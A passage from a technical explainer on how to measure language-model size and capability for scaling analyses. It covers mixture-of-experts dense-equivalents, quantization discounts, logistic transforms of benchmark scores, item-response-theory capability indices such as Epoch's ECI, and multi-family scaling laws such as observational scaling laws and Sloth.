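A common rule of thumb estimates the dense-equivalent size as the geometric mean of the two counts (the square root of their product). As a check on this rule, the table applies both fitted formulas from 2025 to four models from Ludziejewski's experiments, each trained on 16 billion tokens. All sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Active | Experts | Total | Geometric mean | Equivalent, Ludziejewski and colleagues | Equivalent, Abnar and colleagues |
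|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 2 | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.68 | 4 | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 1.24 |
| 0.68 | 8 | 3.31 | 1.50 | 1.19 | 1.75 |
| 0.32 | 32 | 5.00 | 1.27 | 0.93 | 1.20 |

The rule does fairly well for small models. Its estimates fall between those of the two laws in three rows and slightly above both in the last. They are 6% to 36% higher than the Ludziejewski estimates, which are probably the better guide here because they come from a fit to these same runs.

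On a logarithmic axis, the geometric mean weights total and active parameters equally, at 0.5 each. The Ludziejewski equivalents correspond to a weight of 0.34 to 0.39 on total parameters, and the Abnar equivalents to 0.48 to 0.63. Equal weighting is therefore a reasonable compromise between the two fits, although neither implies a weight of exactly 0.5.

### Parameters stored in fewer bits

Two models with the same N can also differ in numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each parameter. Training has usually used sixteen bits. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits, which saves memory but loses detail.

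Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, treated this loss of detail as a reduction in model size. They trained 465 small models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits, and replaced N in Hoffmann's formula with

N_eff = N·(1 − e^(−P/γ))

where P is the number of bits per weight during training and γ is about 2.67. Leaving aside a small offset in the fit, a model trained with 8-bit weights keeps 95% of its parameters in effect, one with 4-bit weights 78%, and one with 3-bit weights 67%. Lowering the precision of the model's intermediate results as well multiplies N_eff by further factors of the same kind.

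Kumar and colleagues found that rounding the weights after training adds a penalty to the loss. The penalty grows by a factor of about 1.4 for each doubling of training tokens and about 5 for each bit removed, while doubling N cuts it by about a fifth. It is therefore largest for small models trained on a lot of text, and a fixed reduction in N can't describe it. Past some point, more training makes the quantized model worse.

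Kumar's fits used models of up to 220 million parameters and integer formats, which space the possible values evenly. Floating-point formats space them more finely near zero. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) analyzes a simpler kind of model theoretically and finds that integer-like rounding shrinks the effective model size, while floating-point-like rounding leaves it almost intact and reduces the effective amount of data. But *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) fits a reduced parameter count to floating-point training and finds that this count falls further as the training data grows.

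A discount fitted to one method of quantized training may be wrong for another. *QuEST* (2025) fits a separate multiplier on N for each precision and finds the best trade-off at around 4 bits, whereas Kumar and colleagues had put it at 7 to 8 bits.

Estimates of N based on download size can also be wrong if they assume the wrong precision. OpenAI stores the expert weights of gpt-oss-120b at 4.25 bits each, so the file is 60.8 GiB. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a file of that size would hold only 33 billion parameters.

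### One model on the horizontal axis

The table below shows where gpt-oss-120b falls on the horizontal axis of a scaling plot under each way of counting parameters. Ludziejewski's law assumes one active expert per token, so the calculation treats the model's four active experts out of 128 as one out of 32. OpenAI says only that the model was trained on "trillions of tokens", so the estimate covers 1 to 10 trillion.

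| Count | Size (billions) | Doublings above the active count |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 5.1 | 0 |
| Clark and colleagues, 64 to 128 experts | 12–14 | 1.3–1.5 |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 13–16 | 1.3–1.6 |
| Geometric mean | 24 | 2.3 |
| *Towards Greater Leverage*, seven times active | 36 | 2.8 |
| Abnar and colleagues | 82 | 4.0 |
| Total, with Kumar's discount for 4.25 bits | 93 | 4.2 |
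| Total parameters | 117 | 4.5 |

Precision changes the model's effective size by a third of a doubling, while the choice between total and active parameters changes it by four and a half doublings. Dense-equivalent estimates range from 12 to 82 billion parameters, which is too wide to settle which count to use. The two laws that roughly agreed on small models differ at least fivefold on this one.

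The formulas explain much of this gap. In Abnar's law, the third term lowers the loss of a model this sparse by 0.20, whatever its size. A large model would need many doublings of its parameter count to get the same reduction, because each doubling lowers its loss only slightly. In Clark's law, the benefit of experts shrinks as models get larger. Both laws are extrapolated here well beyond the experiments behind them, so an analyst who fits a line through dense models and then adds gpt-oss-120b should show the result under several ways of counting parameters.

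### Facts and reasoning

A dense-equivalent size based on loss may not predict benchmark scores. Abnar and colleagues found that models with the same loss did about equally well on tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, regardless of sparsity, but that denser models did better on reading comprehension. The researchers suggest that such tasks need more computation per token, which inactive experts don't provide.

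A stored fact, by contrast, only needs to be somewhere in the weights that the router can reach. *Parameters vs FLOPs* cites *Mixture of Parrots* (2024), which found that adding experts kept improving memorization, while reasoning performance levelled off and fell below that of dense models with the same total parameter count. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that running more experts per token improved reasoning even among models with the same pre-training loss. This evidence suggests that the total count suits tests of factual recall, while a count closer to the active one suits tests of reasoning.

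Reasoning models can make up for a small active parameter count by writing more tokens before they answer, which complicates comparisons based on parameter count. Abnar and colleagues tested this on grade-school mathematics problems with a family of Qwen1.5 models. The one MoE model gained more accuracy per extra word than dense models with a similar active count, though a single model is weak evidence.

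The gap between the two gpt-oss models can depend heavily on the reasoning effort setting. At the highest effort and without tools, they score 92.5% and 91.7% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, despite a 5.6-fold difference in total parameters. At the lowest effort, the gap widens to 13 points. OpenAI attributes the models' strength in mathematics to very long reasoning, and the smaller model's weaker GPQA result to its size. The near-tie at the highest effort may also be partly a ceiling effect, since both models are close to a perfect score.

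## Turning benchmark scores into a measure of capability

Scores close to 100%, like those of the two gpt-oss models on the AIME, can hide a real difference between models, and so can scores close to zero. Analysts who relate capability to size therefore rarely use raw accuracy, and instead convert it to a scale without a floor or ceiling. They also often combine many benchmarks into one capability score.

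### Floors, ceilings and the logistic curve

On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores about 25%. The highest possible score is 100%, or a little less if the answer key contains errors. A straight line has neither limit. If a family scores 40% at 1 billion parameters and 52% at 2 billion, a line that adds 12 points per doubling reaches 100% at 32 billion parameters and exceeds it for larger models.

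A logistic curve is S-shaped. It rises slowly near the floor, fastest in the middle and slowly again near the ceiling:

score = f + (c − f)·σ(a + b·log₂N), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here f is the floor, c is the ceiling, and a and b are the constants to fit. To recover a straight line, an analyst first converts the score to a fraction of the distance from floor to ceiling, p = (score − f)/(c − f), and then takes the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and under this curve they rise by b with every doubling of N.

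A model that scores 70% on the four-option test is (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60 of the way from chance to a perfect score, so its log-odds are ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. If b is 0.5, a model twice the size has log-odds of 0.91. That corresponds to p = 0.71 and a score of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.71, or 78%.

How many percentage points a model gains from doubling in size depends on its starting score. On a test without guessing, again with b = 0.5, a doubling raises a score of 50% to 62%, but a score of 99% only to 99.4%. Estimates of size from score are therefore less precise where the curve is flatter. The table shows the range of sizes that fit a score that is uncertain by one point either way.

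| Score (%) | Range of scores (%) | Largest compatible size ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49–51 | 1.1 |
| 80 | 79–81 | 1.2 |
| 95 | 94–96 | 1.8 |
| 98 | 97–99 | 4.7 |
| 99 | 98–100 | no limit |

The curve is symmetric, so scores of 1%, 2% and 5% are as uninformative as 99%, 98% and 95%. The table somewhat exaggerates the contrast between middling and extreme scores, because extreme scores have less sampling error. On a test of 200 questions, the standard error is 3.5 points at a score of 50% and 1.5 points at 95%. Even so, the error at 95% corresponds to 0.65 doublings of model size, compared with only 0.28 at 50%.

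*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the same effect with the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure on which leading models now score around 170. A FrontierMath score of 50% on that tier would place a model at 161.6 ± 0.75 on the index, while 95% would place it at 176 ± 4. The post assumes equal noise at every score, which again overstates the uncertainty near the maximum score.

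On a benchmark of four-option questions, a model that guesses every answer scores about 25%. If the analyst doesn't correct for this floor, the model gets log-odds of about −1.1, as if it could solve a quarter of the problems. Subtracting the floor fixes this, but log-odds are then undefined for any score of 25% or less, and about half of all models that purely guess score below 25%. Dropping those models keeps only the lucky guessers, which makes small models look better than they are. Fitting the curve to the raw scores avoids this because it can use every model.

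### Principal component analysis

A single benchmark covers only part of the range of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much more capable. At the other end, two recent reasoning models would both get almost perfect scores on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Comparing models across a wide range of sizes therefore requires several benchmarks.

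The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them, which gives every benchmark equal weight. Principal component analysis chooses the weights from the data. It starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, usually with the columns rescaled to the same mean and spread. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Each later component is chosen the same way, but must be uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.

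In a hypothetical group of models, knowledge test scores correlate with mathematics scores at 0.8 and with coding scores at 0.7, and mathematics and coding scores correlate at 0.9. The first principal component then gives knowledge, mathematics and coding weights of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.58. It is nearly a plain average of the three scores, and it accounts for 87% of their variation. The second component has weights of 0.80, −0.19 and −0.57 and accounts for another 10%. A model scores high on it if its knowledge is good relative to its coding. An analyst could reasonably call the first component general capability, and Ruan and colleagues built their capability measure from components of this kind.

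Calling the first principal component "capability" is an interpretation, because the calculation finds whatever varies most in the sample. Adding three coding tests would pull the component towards coding even if the models stayed the same. The calculation also combines benchmark scores linearly, so floors and ceilings distort the result unless the analyst converts the scores first. Its standard form needs a complete table of scores, but developers choose which benchmarks to report, and nobody runs old models on every new test. The dataset that Ho and colleagues used has 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, enough to fill about a fifth of the table.

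### Item response theory

Educational testing has long faced the same difficulty, because students who sit different exams still need comparable marks. Item response theory, the usual solution, estimates the difficulty of the questions together with the ability of the students. Ho and colleagues apply the idea to whole benchmarks:

score(m,b) = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, both on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise around that point, and it is small for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks. The formula does not account for correct guesses, so the scores need adjusting before fitting, or the fit will be off for weak models.

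Models that took different benchmarks can be placed on one scale because other models took both. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 1, and set the difficulty of the easier one at 0. Model Y scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which has log-odds of 2, so its capability is 2. It scores 27% on the hard one, which has log-odds of −1, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 3. Model X takes only the easy benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is 0. Model Z takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, so its capability is 4. Although X and Z have no benchmark in common, the formula places them 4 points apart and predicts that Z would score 98% on the easy one.

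The link in this example depends entirely on Y. If Y's developer had trained it on questions from the hard test, Z would look less capable than it is. Real fits also have to estimate the slopes, so they need many models with overlapping benchmark results. Ho and colleagues dropped every model with three or fewer benchmark results, then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimizing the squared errors, with a small penalty on extreme values.

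The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the differences C_m − D_b unchanged, and so all the predicted scores. Doubling the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. These figures don't mean that GPT-5 is 66% more capable, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would cut that percentage to 9%. Ratios between gaps stay the same whatever the zero and unit, so OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on any version of the scale.

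The capability scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, but changing them in a regression of capability on log N alters only the intercept and slope, not R² or the size that the line implies for a given model. The spacing between scores matters more. Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that modelling assumptions dictate these intervals, as they do for IQ. The objection has some merit, because an S-curve of a different shape would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. Whether capability plots as a straight line against log N therefore depends partly on the chosen curve.

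Ho and colleagues found that their capability score agrees well with an outside measure, the time horizon used by the evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. The capability score predicts the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 over the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath reaches 0.97, but on only about ten models.

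### The Epoch Capabilities Index and its 2026 revision

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this measure as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It computes the index from benchmark scores alone, without using model size, compute or release date, so regressing the index on N is not circular.

The slopes show how much benchmarks differ in the range of capability they cover. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the puzzle test ARC-AGI and the machine-learning test WeirdML the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates similar models more sharply but covers a narrower range.

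In November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it estimates the index, as Álvarez and Barry explain in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026). The original paper found a single best value for each capability, difficulty and slope. Its error bars showed how far a model's capability could move before the overall fit got 5% worse, which measures sensitivity, not probability. The Bayesian version starts with a wide range of possible values for each quantity and works out which combinations remain plausible given all the scores. This gives each model a distribution of plausible capabilities, and Epoch AI publishes its mean and a 90% interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5%.

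The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, and it lets the noise shrink as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. A model must have at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, which excludes models tested only on benchmarks that were far too easy or too hard for them.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the estimates for models stronger than GPT-4 changed by only about one point on average. The gain is in comparisons between models, which can be stated as probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A ranking would put Astra ahead of both without showing that its lead over Opus 5.5 is less certain.

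Regressions that use these intervals need care because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 define the scale and so have no uncertainty. Every other interval describes a position relative to those two models. A regression that weights models by the precision of their scores would give the two infinite weight. The errors of different models are also correlated, since a mistake about one benchmark's difficulty shifts the scores of every model that took it.

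Perfect scores cause a further difficulty because the beta distribution, which Epoch AI uses to describe the noise, covers only values strictly between 0 and 1. Epoch AI therefore counts anything above 99.9% as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this cap affects the results. It does so because a score enters the calculation through its log-odds, which are 6.9 at 99.9% and 9.2 at 99.99%. For a perfect score on a single benchmark whose noise is 10 points at mid-range, raising the cap from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the best-fitting capability by about 2 ECI points if the slope is that of ARC-AGI, and by 6 if it is that of WeirdML. A model's other scores reduce the effect, but it is as large as some of the gaps between leading models.

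The intervals also don't account for the possibility that the scores misrepresent capability. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. Because those are the models whose sizes are known, this problem mainly affects the data analysts use to estimate how capability depends on N.

### One number or several

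Using a single capability score means assuming that a model that is better at one thing is better at everything, apart from noise. Ho and colleagues say this is false but assume it for simplicity. The errors in their fit have a pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimize for different skills.

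Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for some fields, put on the same scale as its general index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra at 166 overall, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra led in mathematics with 170, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Which model counts as more capable depends on the benchmarks included in the average.

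Measuring capability on several axes makes even more sense when relating it to size, because different skills may depend on size differently, as factual recall and reasoning seem to. An index that mixes the two will have a slope between theirs, and that slope will change as new mathematics and coding benchmarks enter the index and old knowledge tests saturate.

Measuring more separate abilities requires more data. Most combinations of model and benchmark have no score, so quite different sets of skills can explain the available scores equally well, and four results are too few to estimate four separate abilities for a model. A reasonable compromise is to use one general score for broad comparisons and a narrow group of benchmarks for questions about a particular skill.

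### How well scale predicts benchmark scores

All of this would be of limited use if benchmark scores did not follow scale. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues asked why specific downstream capabilities, meaning those measured on tasks after pre-training, were so hard to forecast when pre-training loss was so predictable.

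Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is hard to predict from loss, partly because a model gets a mark only if it gives the right option the highest probability. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and a wrong option 0.40, while a larger model gives them 0.40 and 0.45. The larger model's probability for the right option is a third higher, but it still gets no mark. It would have got the mark if the remaining 0.60 had been spread more evenly over the wrong options. Predicting accuracy therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options too, and the loss on the correct text contains little information about those.

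Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, gathered existing data on how task performance relates to pre-training loss. They found that a straight line fitted the results closely in 39% of cases, after a suitable transformation of the variables. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could also change the trend completely. On some tasks, models show no progress until a certain scale and then improve quickly, and on others larger models do worse.

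The other 61% of tasks may still be predictable, because a task that follows an S-curve can fail a test for straightness and still be predicted by fitting the right shape. But an analyst needs results from the steep part of the curve to know where it lies, and small models often don't provide any. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what small training runs can reveal about large ones, better metrics help but don't solve the problem. The review also cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to capability across changes in scale, architecture and tokenizer, as long as the pre-training data stay the same. Models from different developers are rarely trained on the same data.

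In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Stanford researchers addressed the missing information at the bottom of the curve by giving models part of the solution to each problem, so that even small ones scored above zero. In one version, the prompt contains the opening of a worked solution. In another, it contains the whole solution with some of the words hidden. In a third, called logit mixing, a stronger model influences the choice of each token. A hint level H sets the amount of help, and H = 0 is the original benchmark.

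Accuracy rose smoothly with H, much as it does with scale, so one formula could cover both:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the base-10 logarithm of either training compute or parameter count, F is the flat score of models too weak for the task, and L and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve. Above F, a tenfold increase in scale has the same effect as raising H by β₁/β₂. Results from small models given hints show how steeply accuracy rises with scale, and setting H to 0 then forecasts the accuracy of a large model without hints.

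The researchers mainly tested Delphi, an open series of base models from 447 million to 25 billion parameters, with twelve levels of training compute. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Delphi models scored near zero until training compute reached 10²² operations. When shown half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%. The researchers also tested three Qwen families and Google's Gemma-3 on the AIME and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, using parameter count as the measure of scale. In each case they fitted the formula to the smallest models and forecast the scores of the largest. They compared these forecasts with those from an ordinary logistic curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints.

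| Forecast | Error without hints (points) | Error with hints (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Median over all families and benchmarks | 21 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B on the AIME, from the two smallest models | 88.2 | 3.0 |
| Delphi at 10²³ operations on GSM8K, from models up to 10²⁰ | 13 | under 3 |

The Delphi forecast in the last row used logit mixing and extrapolated across a thousandfold increase in compute. The researchers averaged the other two methods' forecasts, and the average beat the baseline on the largest model in 17 of 19 comparisons. Used alone on Delphi, these two methods had large errors in opposite directions once the target was more than ten times beyond the data, so some of the average's accuracy may be due to luck.

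The comparison also favours hints because the main results cover only pairs of family and benchmark where some models scored zero and others didn't, which is where an ordinary logistic fit is weakest. Hints should add much less where a whole family already scores in the middle of the range. Training noise also affects forecast accuracy. With logit mixing, the average error over nine forecasts was 3.3 points when most compute levels had three training runs with different random starts, but 10.2 points with only the runs from the original Delphi release. Published families almost always have only one run per size.

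When scores are near zero, even the ranking of models can depend on the scoring rule. The researchers compared two rankings of seven models that score between 1.7% and 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, one by average accuracy and the other by how many problems each model solved at least once in k attempts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement between the two rankings was 0.62 for five attempts and 0.05 for fifty.

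## Fitting one law to many model families

A shared capability score measures every developer's models on the same scale, but the models still don't fall on one line. In each of two hypothetical families, the score rises by exactly 10 points for every tenfold increase in N.

| Parameters (billions) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older family's score | – | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Newer family's score | 40 | 50 | 60 | – |

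At any given size, the newer family scores 20 points higher. A least-squares line through all six models has a slope of only 4.5 points per tenfold increase in size, less than half the true slope of 10, because the better family has the smaller models. If the newer family's models instead had 100, 1,000 and 10,000 billion parameters and scored 60, 70 and 80, the gap at equal size would still be 20 points, but the pooled slope would be 15.5. R² is 0.21 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, although both slopes are wrong by the same amount, so it is not a reliable measure of the error in the slope.

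A pooled slope is a weighted average of the slope within families and the slope of the line that joins the family averages. In the first case, the averages are 40 points at 100 billion parameters and 50 points at 10 billion, so the joining line falls by 10 points per tenfold increase in parameters. In the second case, it rises by 30. The within-family slope has 73% of the weight in both cases and the joining line has 27%, which gives pooled slopes of 4.5 and 15.5. The joining line's slope reflects both the effect of size and everything else that makes one family better than another.

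Giving each family its own intercept removes the joining line from the calculation. This is the same as subtracting each family's average from its scores and its log sizes before fitting. After this subtraction, all six points lie on one line with a slope of 10 in both cases.

### From one line to a line for every family

Write s for a model's score, x for log₁₀ N, f for its family and e for whatever the fit leaves unexplained. The score can be a capability index or the log-odds from a logistic curve. The simplest model is the pooled regression:

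s = a + b·x + e

Owen (2024), in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, pooled public models from many developers in this way, with training compute C in place of N. As Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sloth*, Owen's best-performing versions apply a logistic curve to a + b·log C, with the same a and b for every family. This approach needs only two or three constants per benchmark and can make a prediction for any model whose compute is known, even a new developer's first. But it assumes that N and D matter only through their product, and it ignores differences between families, which then inflate the error or distort the slope.

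Family intercepts let each family sit at its own height:

s = a_f + b·x + e

The fit has one intercept per family and a common slope, b. A family with a single model adds nothing to the estimate of b, because its intercept can always be set to fit that model exactly. In a family of three to five models, the intercept is estimated from very few scores, so one lucky result shifts the predictions for the whole family.

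Letting the slopes differ as well amounts to fitting each family separately:

s = a_f + b_f·x + e

A slope fitted separately to a small family is imprecise. Suppose scores scatter around their family's line with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the family has Llama 2's three sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The standard error of the slope is then 2.7 points per tenfold increase in parameters, which is large if the true slope is 10. If the scatter also had to be estimated from those three models, only one degree of freedom would remain, and the 95% interval would extend 12.7 standard errors either side of the estimate. With five models, it would extend 3.2 standard errors. If 21 families with the same three sizes shared a slope, fitting them together would reduce its standard error to 0.6 points.

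Partial pooling is a compromise between a common line and separate ones. It treats the family constants as draws from a common distribution, whose spread the fit also estimates:

s = a_f + b_f·x + e, with a_f ~ Normal(a, τ²) and b_f ~ Normal(b, ω²)

Partial pooling shrinks each family's estimate towards the average, and shrinks it more when the family has little data. If the intercepts are known, a family's partially pooled slope is a weighted average of its own estimate and the average slope across families. Its own estimate gets weight ω²/(ω² + SE²), where ω is the standard deviation of slopes between families and SE is the standard error of the family's estimate. Suppose ω is 2, the average slope is 10, and a three-model family with Llama 2's sizes has an estimated slope of 16. That estimate gets a weight of 0.35, so the partially pooled slope is 12.1. The Qwen1.5 family has seven sizes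 from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, so the same estimate would get a weight of 0.77 and shrink only to 14.6.

Partial pooling of the intercepts also assumes that a family's height is unrelated to the size of its models, which is false in the two-family example. If scores there had a scatter of 5 points and family heights had a standard deviation of 10, partial pooling would on average give slopes of 9.4 and 10.6 instead of 10. These are much closer than the pooled fit's 4.5 and 15.5, but still slightly biased. Adding each family's average log size as another predictor removes the remaining bias.

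### Observational scaling laws

Ruan and colleagues started from the family-specific version and added a step between compute and performance. Each model has a short list of capabilities, S. Compute determines S at a rate that depends on the family, and S determines performance on any particular task in the same way for every family:

S = θ_f·log C + ν_f

accuracy = h·σ(β·S + α)

Here θ_f and ν_f are the family's slope and intercept for each capability, β contains the weight of each capability in a task, and h allows for a maximum score slightly below 100%. Families can therefore differ in how much capability they get from the same compute, but two models with the same capabilities should perform alike on a new task, whoever built them.

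To measure S, the researchers collected scores on eight standard benchmarks for 77 base models in 21 families, including code models such as StarCoder and the Phi models, which Microsoft trained partly on synthetic text. Principal component analysis reduced each model's eight scores to three numbers that accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first component accounted for nearly 80% and is roughly a weighted average of all eight scores. The second emphasizes mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Within each family whose models had comparable training recipes, the first component rose linearly with log compute, with an R² above 0.9.

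The family constants also allow Ruan and colleagues to express any model's capability as the compute that a reference family would need to match it. They chose Llama 2 as the reference. A simplified version of the calculation, with MMLU alone in place of the three components, shows how much families differ. Llama 2 scores 43.8% at 7 billion parameters and 69.8% at 70 billion, with exactly ten times the compute, and a logistic curve with a 25% floor through those two points gives these equivalents:

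| Model | Parameters (billions) | MMLU (%) | Actual compute (10²¹ operations) | Llama 2 compute for the same score (10²¹ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 | 30.9 | 387 | 10 |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 | 57.9 | 23 | 312 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7 | 62.0 | 168 | 436 |

By this measure, BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, used 38 times more compute than Llama 2 would have needed to reach the same score, and Phi-2 used 14 times less. A single benchmark exaggerates such gaps, and BLOOM's score is so close to chance that its estimate is very uncertain. Ruan and colleagues point out that Phi-2's figure leaves out the compute other models used to generate its training text. Even so, no single curve through N or C could describe all three models.

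The researchers fitted the law to the 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² operations, the compute used for the smallest Llama 2, and predicted the performance of the other 30. They used tasks, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, that earlier work had called emergent because performance seemed to jump at some scale. Across dozens of models, performance on these tasks followed steep but smooth S-curves. Predictions from the three components were clearly more accurate than those from training compute. Predictions from parameter count were the least accurate, probably because the families differ so much in the amount and quality of their data.

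The advantage held in most checks. When the researchers varied the share of models in the test set from 60% to 5%, the components had lower overall error than compute or size in seven of eight set-ups for the emergent tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compute alone gave reasonable predictions, possibly because averaging over many tasks cancels some of the noise. When fitted to weaker models, the method also predicted GPT-4's results on two tests of AI agents, although the fits covered few models and the test sets only one or two.

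Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them against later releases. By September they had 20 new models from eight families, including Meta's Llama 3.1 at 405 billion parameters. The formulas extrapolated well to the emergent tasks. They were somewhat inaccurate for school mathematics problems when the models answered without writing out their reasoning, but still more accurate than the formulas based on compute. Because the predictions were registered in advance, the researchers could not have tuned their choices to the test models.

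The method uses a model's own scores on the standard benchmarks to predict its performance on something harder. To forecast how Llama 2 70B would answer questions in Persian, for example, someone must already have trained it and tested it on MMLU and the other standard benchmarks. Size and compute enter only through the family-specific equation for S. The paper's tests therefore support the claim that capabilities transfer between benchmarks in the same way for all families. They provide much less evidence about how well N or C would predict the capabilities of a model that nobody has tested.

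The approach needs only some of the models in the full collection, and their variety can matter more than their number. For an experiment on prompting methods, the researchers chose whole model families to minimize the expected prediction error. Twelve models chosen this way gave nearly the same curves as all 47, while 16 or 20 models picked at random did much worse. One recommended set of twelve consists of the Llama 2, Llama 3, DeepSeek-Coder and Falcon families, which cover strong models, weak models and programming specialists.

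### Sloth: common slopes for a few skills

Maia Polo and colleagues took on the harder task of predicting a large model's scores before anyone has trained it, using its planned N and D and the scores of a smaller sibling. Their law, Sloth, gives each family its own intercept but shares the slopes, and it applies both to a few latent skills instead of to every benchmark. For skill k in family f,

skill = α_fk + β_k1·ln N + β_k2·ln D + β_k3·ln N·ln D

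Each benchmark's score is then a logistic function of a weighted sum of the skills, with a floor to account for guessing. In the more flexible version, a small neural network replaces the logistic curve. The last term in the formula, which economists use in models of production, allows extra parameters to help more when a model has been trained on more text.

Predicting benchmark scores through a few skills requires far fewer constants. With 12 benchmarks and 53 families, counting base and instruction-tuned models separately, a law with an intercept for each family on each benchmark has 672 constants, while the basic form of Sloth with three skills has 228. A new family has only three constants of its own, so one small model's scores across all the benchmarks are enough to determine them.

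In the main experiment, Maia Polo and colleagues included only the smallest member of each test family in the fit and predicted the performance of the rest. They compared Sloth with a pooled logistic curve like Owen's and with a version that added family intercepts. The table gives the average absolute error across six older benchmarks, in percentage points, for six of the 19 test families. The Sloth columns are for the flexible version with three skills.

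| Family | Pooled curve on compute | Family intercepts | Sloth, shared intercept | Sloth, family intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 9.1 | 9.1 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Gemma | 8.0 | 9.1 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3 | 10.5 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| StarCoder2 | 13.8 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 7.3 |
| Yi-1.5 | 11.0 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| Average of the six | 10.4 | 5.9 | 8.1 | 5.3 |

For these families, using results from one small model in the same family nearly halves the pooled curve's error. The gain is largest for unusual families. StarCoder2, for example, consists of code models that were tested here mostly on general knowledge and common sense, and no shared intercept fits it well. For Gemma, the family intercept made the forecast slightly worse, because an intercept estimated from one model carries that model's peculiarities into the forecasts for the rest of the family.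 Family intercepts also increased the error in at least one other test family, where the pooled curve missed by 2.6 points, the version with family intercepts by 5.1 and Sloth by 7.6. Partial pooling should help in such cases, because it would pull an intercept based on one model back towards the average.

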